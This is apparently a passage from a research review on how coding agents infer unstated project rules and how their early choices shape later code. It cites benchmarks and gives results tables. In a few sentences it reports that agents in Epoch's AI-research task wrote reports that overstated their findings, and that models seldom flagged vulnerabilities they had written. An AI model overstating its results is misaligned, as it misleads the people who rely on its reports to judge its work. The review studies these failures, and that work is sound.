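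2. It searches the file for all functions to which the rule might apply. Five of them support it: `first`, `last`, `random`, `min` and `max`.
3. It also finds two counterexamples. For an empty input, `sum` returns its starting value, normally zero, and `join` returns an empty string.
4. It narrows the rule to filters that select one element from their input, then checks the new version against the code again.

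A model that only counted would have found that five of seven functions follow the pattern and might have treated `sum` and `join` as mistakes. But the exceptions make sense, because the sum of no numbers is zero, whereas an empty list has no first element. The narrower rule fits the code better and has a plausible reason behind it. This procedure is risky because anyone can rescue a bad rule by excluding whatever contradicts it. He and colleagues limit the risk by allowing only one revision at this stage and one more during final checks.

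RepoNorm also tries not to count the same decision twice. For example, the filters `min` and `max` share a helper function, so their agreement doesn't come from two separate implementations. Even after RepoNorm accepts the Jinja rule, it labels the rule "observed" because only the code supports it. It reserves "required" for stated requirements and enforced settings, and "recommended" for explicit advice. An agent can therefore see that a pattern is well supported without assuming that anyone requires it.

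A single example can also justify a rule if it comes with a reason. Tiktoken, a library that splits text into tokens, has one function that catches an error caused by certain malformed characters, repairs the text and tries again, with a comment explaining why. When DeepSeek V4 Flash added a new way of encoding text, it left out this repair, and its code still passed all 18 functional checks. The reason in the comment applies equally to the new code, so it supports a rule that a statistical method could not infer from one example.

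He and colleagues tested RepoNorm on 121 tasks from six Python projects, using three fairly small models. They had identified 160 norms relevant to the tasks and written automatic checks for them. The table shows average compliance without and with RepoNorm's files.

| Model | All norms | Contribution norms | Behavioral norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 65.6% → 72.6% | 33.8% → 49.2% | 96.5% → 96.0% |
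| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 63.9% → 68.7% | 32.2% → 43.4% | 94.8% → 93.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 57.6% → 63.4% | 25.3% → 33.3% | 87.6% → 90.3% |

Contribution norms cover things like tests, documentation, typing and style. For example, Jinja's contribution guide requires a changelog entry with every code change. Without RepoNorm, Qwen passed all 171 functional checks on one Jinja task but did not update the changelog. Behavioral norms concern how the program works, including how it handles empty input. Compliance with these norms was already high, and none of the changes in compliance was statistically clear.

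The gains are therefore weaker evidence for inferring rules from code than the Jinja example might suggest. Many contribution norms are written down somewhere, so much of the benefit may have come from finding those documents and showing their rules to the agent. He and colleagues didn't test the parts of their system separately, so nobody knows how much the inferred rules contributed.

GPT-6 Astra judged 86% of a sample of 300 accepted rules to be correct in every detail. Two human reviewers agreed with each other on 126 of 140 rules, and with GPT-6 Astra on 114 of those 126. But the accepted rules fully covered only 22% of the 160 norms. When an automated reviewer accepted more of the uncertain candidates, coverage rose to 52.5% and precision fell to 75%. For now, a developer who wants most of a project's real rules must accept many false ones or sort through them by hand.

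### Rules in a project's history

A project's history shows what people changed to arrive at its current code. *Learning to Commit* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses those past changes as practice for an agent. The agent gets a description of an old task and attempts it without seeing the solution. It then compares its attempt with the change the maintainers accepted and keeps a document of what it missed, which it can revise after later tasks.

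Comparing its own attempt with the accepted change is a sensible way for an agent to look for informative conventions. The agent learns nothing new if the two match, but a difference points to something it wouldn't have done by default. That difference could still be an accident of one programmer's taste, though the agent may notice this from later changes.

The evidence that it works is thin. Li and colleagues used one internal repository, with 24 past changes for practice and seven later tasks for testing, and ran only Claude Opus 4.6. They measured the overlap between the files the agent edited and those the maintainers had edited. In the best of four settings, the overlap was 80% with the document and 61% without it. But the score without the document ranged from 61% to 72% across the settings, presumably by chance, since the agent had no document in any of them. Averaged over the four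 settings, the overlap was 78% with the document and 68% without it. With seven tasks, going from no overlap to complete overlap on one task raises the average by 14 points, and the agent did improve that much on one task, a concurrency bug.

The document didn't help with code style. In one setting, two AI judges preferred the style of the agent without the document in 38% of comparisons, preferred the agent with it in 27%, and rated the rest as ties. Perhaps an agent already picks up most of a project's style from the files it reads, and history is more useful for learning where a change belongs and which existing functions to reuse.

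### Planting rules to see whether agents find them

It's hard to score an agent's guesses about the rules of a real project, because even the project's maintainers may disagree about them. Sapunov (2026), in *Theory of Code Space*, avoids this problem by generating small Python projects, each with 27 to 30 modules and 15 or 16 planted rules. One rule forbids the stages of a data-processing pipeline from importing each other directly, and a test enforces it. An agent can take 20 actions, such as opening a file or searching, and must regularly report what it believes about the project's structure.

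Sapunov scored the reported rules with F1, a measure that is 1 only if an agent finds every planted rule and reports no false ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.78, GPT-5.3-Codex 0.74 and Gemini 3 Flash 0.13, with three other Gemini models in between. Each model ran once on each of three projects, which all had the same basic architecture. The scoring allowed for small differences in how a model described a rule, and under strict scoring nearly every result was close to zero.

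Every model had scored zero with an earlier prompt. The models improved after Sapunov defined the fields of the report and added an example of each type of rule. Some of that improvement is better formatting, but the new prompt also told the agents what kinds of rules to look for, which they wouldn't be told in an ordinary task. The planted rules also had supporting evidence, such as a test or a consistent structure. A harder and more realistic experiment would add coincidences that look like rules and check whether agents leave them out.

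### When a regularity should be binding

A stated reason or an enforcement mechanism is better evidence of a rule than a large number of examples. The comment in Tiktoken turns one example into a rule for any new code with the same problem. A test that fails when two pipeline stages import each other does the same. To judge whether a pattern matters, an agent should therefore look for comments, tests, settings and past corrections before counting examples.

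If the only evidence for a rule is a count, its strength depends on how many people independently chose something they wouldn't have done anyway. Coding agents make this harder to judge. An agent that sees six string endpoints will almost certainly write a seventh, and the next agent will see seven. The pattern looks stronger each time, but nobody has made a new decision about it, unless a reviewer would have objected. Sun and colleagues warn that vulnerabilities could spread the same way, with each copied flaw becoming an example for later agents. Counting was more informative when Engler and colleagues studied Linux, because its developers also copied from each other but had to write each call themselves.

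An accident can also become binding. If other programs already read string identifiers from six endpoints, the people who wrote them will expect strings from the seventh, even if the first programmer chose strings on a whim. Following a harmless convention like this is usually right whatever its origin, because consistency has some value and takes little effort. But a pattern that is a defect by general standards, such as missing bounds checks, isn't binding however often it occurs.

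An agent can't resolve many of the cases in between from the repository alone. Shah and colleagues suggest that a robot whose inferences conflict with its instructions could tell Alice about the conflict and ask what she wants. A coding agent could do the same in its message at the end of a task. In the C and C++ projects, Claude Opus 5.5 raised the possibility of the vulnerability in 11.8% of the cases where it had written one, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

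## What specifies an agent in an open-ended task

Comments, tests and past corrections can guide an agent only if they already exist. An open-ended task has many acceptable results and little precedent. The agent may be starting a new project in an empty folder. It may be doing research, where a group's past papers show how to present a finding but not what to discover. Or it may be well into a project that began empty, where it wrote most of the existing code itself.

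### A new project

In *The gap between a Helpful Assistant and a Senior Engineer*, a programmer who blogs as ezyang considers the request "implement a CLI calculator" (one that runs in a terminal). Most people would be baffled if the agent also built a test suite, a crash reporter and a telemetry system, which sends usage data back to the developers. But if the developer plans to release the calculator to users, leaving out the tests would be negligent. Telemetry might suit a company's internal tool whose users have consented, but it would be wildly inappropriate in an open-source program that runs only on the user's own machine.

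Both developers have a specification by Turner's criterion, since each would reject the other's program, but neither specification is in the agent's context. The agent has only the request and its own defaults, so it will probably write much the same short script for both, and one of them will reject it.

ezyang compares this with hiring an experienced engineer to lead a multi-year project. The new hire would start by reading documents, talking to people and doing small tasks, and only later write much code. An agent could get the same background in three ways:

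- The developer writes it all down, and does so again for every new project.
- The developer gives the agent reusable instructions for finding things out, though some of the answers may be available only from people.
- The model keeps learning on the job, as a person does. But it can't learn what happens when a feature reaches users until one does, however long that takes.

Anthropic and OpenAI both ask their models to look beyond the literal request. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to attend to unstated standards and to read instructions neither too literally nor too liberally. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, says they should consider the intent and context behind an instruction as well as its wording. But a model can't tell from such general guidance whether anyone plans to release the calculator.

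After the first request, an agent can consult the earlier conversation and the repository. *EvoCode-Bench* (2026) includes tasks that open with a detailed request and continue with terse ones, so the agent has to infer what the user wants from these sources. By then the repository reflects both the user's requirements and the agent's own guesses.

### How a guess becomes a precedent

Suppose a user asks for a web application one page at a time and never says how to store data. Each page could keep its own copy of the data, or all pages could read from a shared store.

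1. The agent builds the first page and picks one of the two designs, for no particular reason.
2. The page looks right in the browser, so the user moves on without reading the code.
3. At the next request, the agent searches for similar code and finds the first page. Nothing in the file shows whether a person chose the design or an agent guessed.
4. The first page makes the same design more probable, so the second page usually follows it.
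5. At the third request the agent finds two examples that agree.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model starts with even odds and each page it finds multiplies the odds of that page's design by 3, as each handler did in the earlier worked example. The second page then has a 75% chance of matching the first. If it does, the third has a 90% chance of matching them, and if that matches too, the fourth has a 96% chance. All ten pages match in 64% of projects, compared with 0.2% if a coin toss decided each page's design.

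How much the agent's behavior varies depends on where the rerun starts. If someone reruns only the tenth request, with nine matching pages in place, the result will hardly ever change. But if they rerun the whole project from an empty folder, the tenth page will use each of the two designs half the time, which is one bit of entropy. The agent's own code has narrowed its choices within each project without making either design more likely overall. Similarly, within a single answer, the branching factor falls as the output gets longer.

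If an agent writes ten matching pages, it may have copied its own earlier pages, but a strong default or a plan made at the start would also make them match. To find out whether it was copying, an experimenter has to change the early choice and see whether the later ones change with it.

### Experiments that change the early work

Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, came closest to doing this, although they were testing whether a model favors cloud services from the company behind it. They had ten models each write small repositories of ten files, for 2,000 runs in total. In one scenario, the first four files send and receive messages through a cloud service of the agent's choice. Four later files summarize text, screen it for unsafe content, translate it and store documents. Each of these also needs a cloud service, but the choice of messaging service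 doesn't constrain which one the agent can use.

| Model | Used its own provider in the first file | Own provider's share of the later files, when it had |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.6% | 90.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 40.9% | 79.3% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 4.5% | 77.8% |

Qwen's result looks the most like an effect of precedent. It rarely chose Alibaba, its own provider, for the first file, but when it did, it mostly stayed with Alibaba afterward. There were only a handful of these runs, though, and they may come from scenarios where Alibaba's services fit well.

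To test these explanations further, Catal and colleagues compared each model with models from companies that had no services in the benchmark, using runs of the same scenario with the same provider in the first file. Four of the five models they could compare stuck with their own provider more often than the outside models did, by 30 to 47 percentage points. So a good part of the persistence is a standing preference for that provider, which would have pulled the later files toward it anyway.

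The researchers also made the first choice for three of the models, either by supplying a finished first file or by naming its provider in the prompt. The later files largely followed the chosen provider, though more so when it was the model's own, which is evidence that an early choice causes later ones. They then gave the models one file at a time, withholding the later tasks until the first file was done, so that no model could plan the whole repository. Persistence was still 66% to 87%, although for Gemini 2.5 Flash it fell from 95% to 76%. Planning ahead explains some of the agreement in that model, but not most of it.

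A supplied first file isn't the agent's own work, but that matters little if an agent treats all the code it finds alike, as the steps above assume. A more serious limitation is that staying with one cloud provider has practical benefits: one account, one bill and one set of passwords. An agent might repeat a choice of provider for those reasons and be less likely to repeat an arbitrary choice, such as a date format.

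In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave a model a dictionary that listed a number for each of many common words. On every turn, the model looked up a word and added its number to a running total. The researchers rewrote the model's record of its own earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong. They counted a new answer as correct if the model added properly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. The more errors they planted, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, and making the model larger didn't help.

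Models that think before answering were unaffected by the planted errors, and thinking models are now common in coding agents, so this particular failure may have mostly gone away. A thinking model can redo a sum and find the error. The same result shouldn't be assumed for arbitrary choices, such as which of two equally good date formats to use, where there is no error to find and following the earlier choice is usually right.

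### Building on agent code instead of human code

In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) removed the contents of certain functions from the early human code in real projects and had an agent rewrite them. They kept a rewrite only if it passed the project's existing tests and hadn't already solved the next task by accident. The agent then attempted that next task twice, once starting from its own rewrite and once from the original human code.

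The four models included Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, and the tasks came from four benchmarks. In 12 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, the agent solved fewer tasks when it started from its own code than from human code, with a gap of up to 13.1 percentage points. Altogether, the two starting points led to different outcomes in 454 cases, and in 64% of them the agent succeeded only when it started from the human code.

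Small changes in behavior predicted which of the early versions would cause trouble, but the usual measures of code quality, such as length and complexity, did not. An agent might add a check that rejects some inputs, or its code might return an empty value where the human code would have raised an error. When the rewrite changed input checks or error handling in this way, the odds that only the human version led to success were 1.83 times as high.

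These differences mostly persisted. A language model that reviewed the cases judged that the second task left the altered behavior unchanged in 85.9% of them, and that the agent rewrote the function in only 6.9%. An early guess about errors therefore tends to survive the next request. But the study doesn't show whether such guesses spread, because Patel and colleagues used chains of only two steps and didn't record whether the agent repeated the guess in new functions.

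Agent code might also do worse because people wrote the tests for the second task with the human version in front of them. If a test expects a particular error, code that raises a different one can fail even when both errors are reasonable. The judge linked the altered behavior to the failing test in only about a fifth of cases, and nobody knows what caused most of the other failures.

### Long projects that start from nothing

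Other benchmarks run for longer but leave the agent's early code in place. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) is designed to do this. Its 36 problems each grow over three to eight stages and specify only how the program should behave from the outside. In one, the agent builds a tool for searching source code. The first stage covers only Python files, the second adds JavaScript and C++, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent that writes Python's rules directly into the search function will have to rework it twice.

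At each stage the agent gets the new requirements and its old code, but no memory of the conversation that produced it. Anything it carries forward, it must have read in the files. (The hidden tests and quality scores never reach it.)

One of those scores, which the researchers call erosion, tracks how much of a program's complexity sits in a few overgrown functions. Each function gets a mass,

$$\text{mass}(f) = CC(f) \times \sqrt{SLOC(f)}$$

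where $CC$ counts the independent paths through the function and $SLOC$ its lines of code. Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with more than ten paths. A program with one function of 20 paths and 16 lines (a mass of 80) and five functions of 2 paths and 4 lines (4 each) has an erosion of 80%. The other score, verbosity, is the share of lines that are duplicates or match known wasteful patterns.

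Across 15 models, erosion rose during 77% of the projects and verbosity during 75.5%. In one project, the main function Claude Opus 4.7 wrote grew from 38 lines to 240 in eight stages. The function handled seven command-line options, and the model repeated the same pair of branches for each one instead of moving them into a shared helper. This looks like an agent following its own earlier code. Across all the projects, duplicated code grew by 96%, while the density of wasteful patterns barely changed.

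The same figures have other explanations. Programs get harder to keep tidy as requirements accumulate, whoever writes them. Adding a branch to an existing function is also the quickest way to meet a new requirement, so an agent with that habit would do it at every stage even if someone else had written the earlier code. Orlanski and colleagues compared the agents with 473 human projects. Erosion rose in 53% of those projects, and their code was about half as eroded as the agents' code. But they sampled human commits, which are often small changes to mature software, whereas each of the agents' stages adds a major feature to a program only a few stages old. Orlanski and colleagues also never replaced an agent's early code with a cleaner version, so their results are consistent with the precedent explanation but don't test it.

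*EvoWeb* (Nukrai, Alon and colleagues, 2026) gives a coding agent ten successive requests for each of 32 web applications. The agent keeps its code and conversation history throughout. After each follow-up request, a second agent opens the application in a browser and runs five tests. Three cover the new feature, one checks that it works with an earlier feature, and one repeats a test from an earlier request. The coding agent never receives the results.

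The main score, called Grade, allows for users who give up. A user with tolerance $t$ continues only while every request so far has scored at least $t$, and Grade averages the results over all values of $t$ from 0 to 1. If $a_r$ is the share of tests passed at request $r$, and $R$ is the number of requests, this works out to

$$\text{Grade} = \frac{1}{R}\Big(a_1 + \sum_{r=2}^{R} a_r \min_{j<r} a_j\Big)$$

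An agent that scores 0.6 on the second of ten requests and 1 on the rest gets a Grade of 0.64. If the 0.6 comes on the last request instead, the Grade is 0.96. A low Grade can therefore result from one early low score followed by perfect scores, so it doesn't measure decline.

Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3 led the 14 models, with Grades of 0.694 and 0.684. The separate results for each kind of test are more informative about early choices. The eight models with published figures averaged 0.58 on tests of earlier features, 0.55 on tests of new ones and 0.51 on tests of whether the two worked together. Among the last three requests, accuracy was lower for features that relied on more of the earlier ones. Errors that broke the running application were also more common in later requests.

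Nukrai and colleagues found one pattern that matches the invented example of the web pages. Claude Haiku 4.5 often gave each page its own copy of the data, so a record added on one page never appeared on pages it built later. The first such page may have served as a model for the rest, or Haiku may do this by default. The tests check what the application does rather than how the agent wrote it, and no run replaced the agent's earlier code. As with the previous benchmark, the results fit the idea that early choices constrain later work, but they can't show that the agent copied those choices.

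A third project, *Beyond Isolated Tasks*, put agents through 963 successive changes to six Python repositories. It reports that testing one task at a time overestimates agents' abilities by up to 20 percentage points, because it hides the effects of past mistakes. This is a good reason to worry about early errors, but it doesn't show that agents copy them, since an early mistake can also break later work directly.

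### Research and other work outside code

In the cases so far, a working program at least limited what counted as acceptable. Research often has a clear measure of success but no example of how to achieve it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of this kind built by Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI. Agents had to invent a method for training language models that worked as well as one from a recent paper they hadn't seen. In that method, a model teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes.

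The agents ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both wrote reports that overstated their findings. I think they fell short mainly because they couldn't find a good enough idea, not because the task lacked a precedent to specify it. The goal was clear, and the agents could measure progress toward it.

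Unstated standards matter more in ordinary office work. Epoch AI also gave models tasks its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards it applies to people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Kelly Hong, 2026) reported results for newer models. None of the six models it covered met the group's standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are about equal on Epoch's index of benchmark results. One possible reason is that most benchmarks spell out what counts as success, while employers leave much of it unsaid, and the models may differ in how well they infer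 the rest. They may also differ in skills that benchmarks don't measure.

On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. An agent with that preference would be a poor judge of its own first draft, and once it accepts the draft, its later work builds on it. That resembles the web application whose first page set the style for the rest. But Hong graded finished work and didn't test what the models would do without their first attempts. The models might have kept their drafts just because a second try seemed unnecessary.

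### What each remedy fixes and what it costs

The invented web application shows roughly how much more early corrections help than late ones. If the user wants a shared data store but doesn't say so, all ten pages use one in 32% of projects. If a reviewer checks only the first page and corrects it if needed, that rises to 64%. Reviewing the first two pages raises it to 85%, and reviewing the first three raises it to 95%. Correcting only the tenth page would do nothing for the other nine. Real numbers will differ, but early corrections should still help more wherever an agent follows its own code.

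**Early human review** also catches things that nobody thought to test, such as the altered error handling in Patel and colleagues' experiment, which passed every existing test. It takes time from somebody who knows what the project needs. A quick look may not be enough, since length and complexity, which reviewers often use as warning signs, didn't predict which rewrites would fail later.

**Questions to the user** suit choices that the user can settle in a sentence, such as whether anyone will release the calculator. They are the easiest remedy when the agent asks the right question, but otherwise they annoy the user. As ezyang points out, people would be surprised if a coding agent started asking about partner teams and the organization's priorities. Waiting for answers also takes time. Anthropic's constitution suggests that on long tasks Claude look for ways to avoid this delay, for instance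 by asking a question while it continues to work, or by making choices that are clear and easy to reverse. Asking helps less in research, because the user may not know what a good answer looks like until they see a draft.

A few examples can convey what a user would struggle to describe. When Catal and colleagues supplied the first file, it influenced the choice of provider in later files that did not need to use the same one. This influence is also a risk, because an agent may copy parts of an example that its author never thought about, and the author has to notice them in advance. In the Flask experiment, one of the two agents also followed a single line of example code much less reliably than a written rule.

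**Stated priorities** take almost no effort to write. Orlanski and colleagues measured their effect over a long project by giving three models a list of wasteful and over-engineered patterns to avoid. The table shows the results without and with the list.

| Model | Stages passing every test | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 11.2% → 11.2% | 64% → 42% | 46% → 31% | $0.66 → $0.73 |
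| GPT 5.4 | 10.7% → 9.2% | 51% → 28% | 33% → 24% | $0.72 → $0.90 |
| GPT 5.5 | 14.8% → 9.2% | 49% → 21% | 32% → 21% | $1.51 → $1.68 |

The code was much cleaner, but it generally got worse at about the same rate from stage to stage. Only GPT 5.4's code improved between the first stage and the last. This counts somewhat against the idea that copying causes the decline, because if agents mainly imitated their own code, a cleaner start should have led to cleaner additions. Growing requirements look like the better explanation for most of the decline.

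GPT 5.5 also completed fewer stages with the list, 18 of 196 instead of 29. The figures without the list come from each model's best run, so the comparison probably exaggerates the loss. Written priorities need upkeep as well. In the instruction files that Ghimire and Damian studied, developers corrected only 61% of the outdated references to files and folders.

**Executable checks** protect what already works. The agents in both long benchmarks saw no test results between requests, so a developer who runs tests after every change should lose fewer old features than they did. Checks do add work, and even the fairly light version in *EvoWeb* needed five tests per request and a second model to run them. Regehr's case for checks is strongest when somebody already knows what a correct result must do. In the invention task, the agents could measure a training method to see how far they had to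 go, but they still had to think of the method themselves.

Relying on precedent causes another problem when the user wants something new. Epoch AI ran its invention task on two newer models that already knew about the human method. They did better, though they still didn't fully solve the task. That knowledge is useful to an organization that only needs a good training method, but when the goal is a new method, an example of the old one encourages the agent to rebuild it. A higher score is then weak evidence of originality.

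Precedent can also make results more varied. *EvoWeb* used Claude Fable 5 to write most of its benchmark's requests. To keep different applications from ending up with the same few generic features, an agent found two real websites with a similar purpose for each application, and Fable 5 adapted features from them. Each application had its own precedents, which made it differ from the model's defaults and from the other applications.

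Whether examples reduce originality depends partly on how many projects share them and partly on what they show. If every project uses the same template, that template becomes the new default. A research group could give an agent three past reports to teach it how to cite sources and lay out charts, but the agent would probably also pick up which questions the group tends to ask. If the group wants new questions, it would do better to state the formatting rules and leave the reports out.
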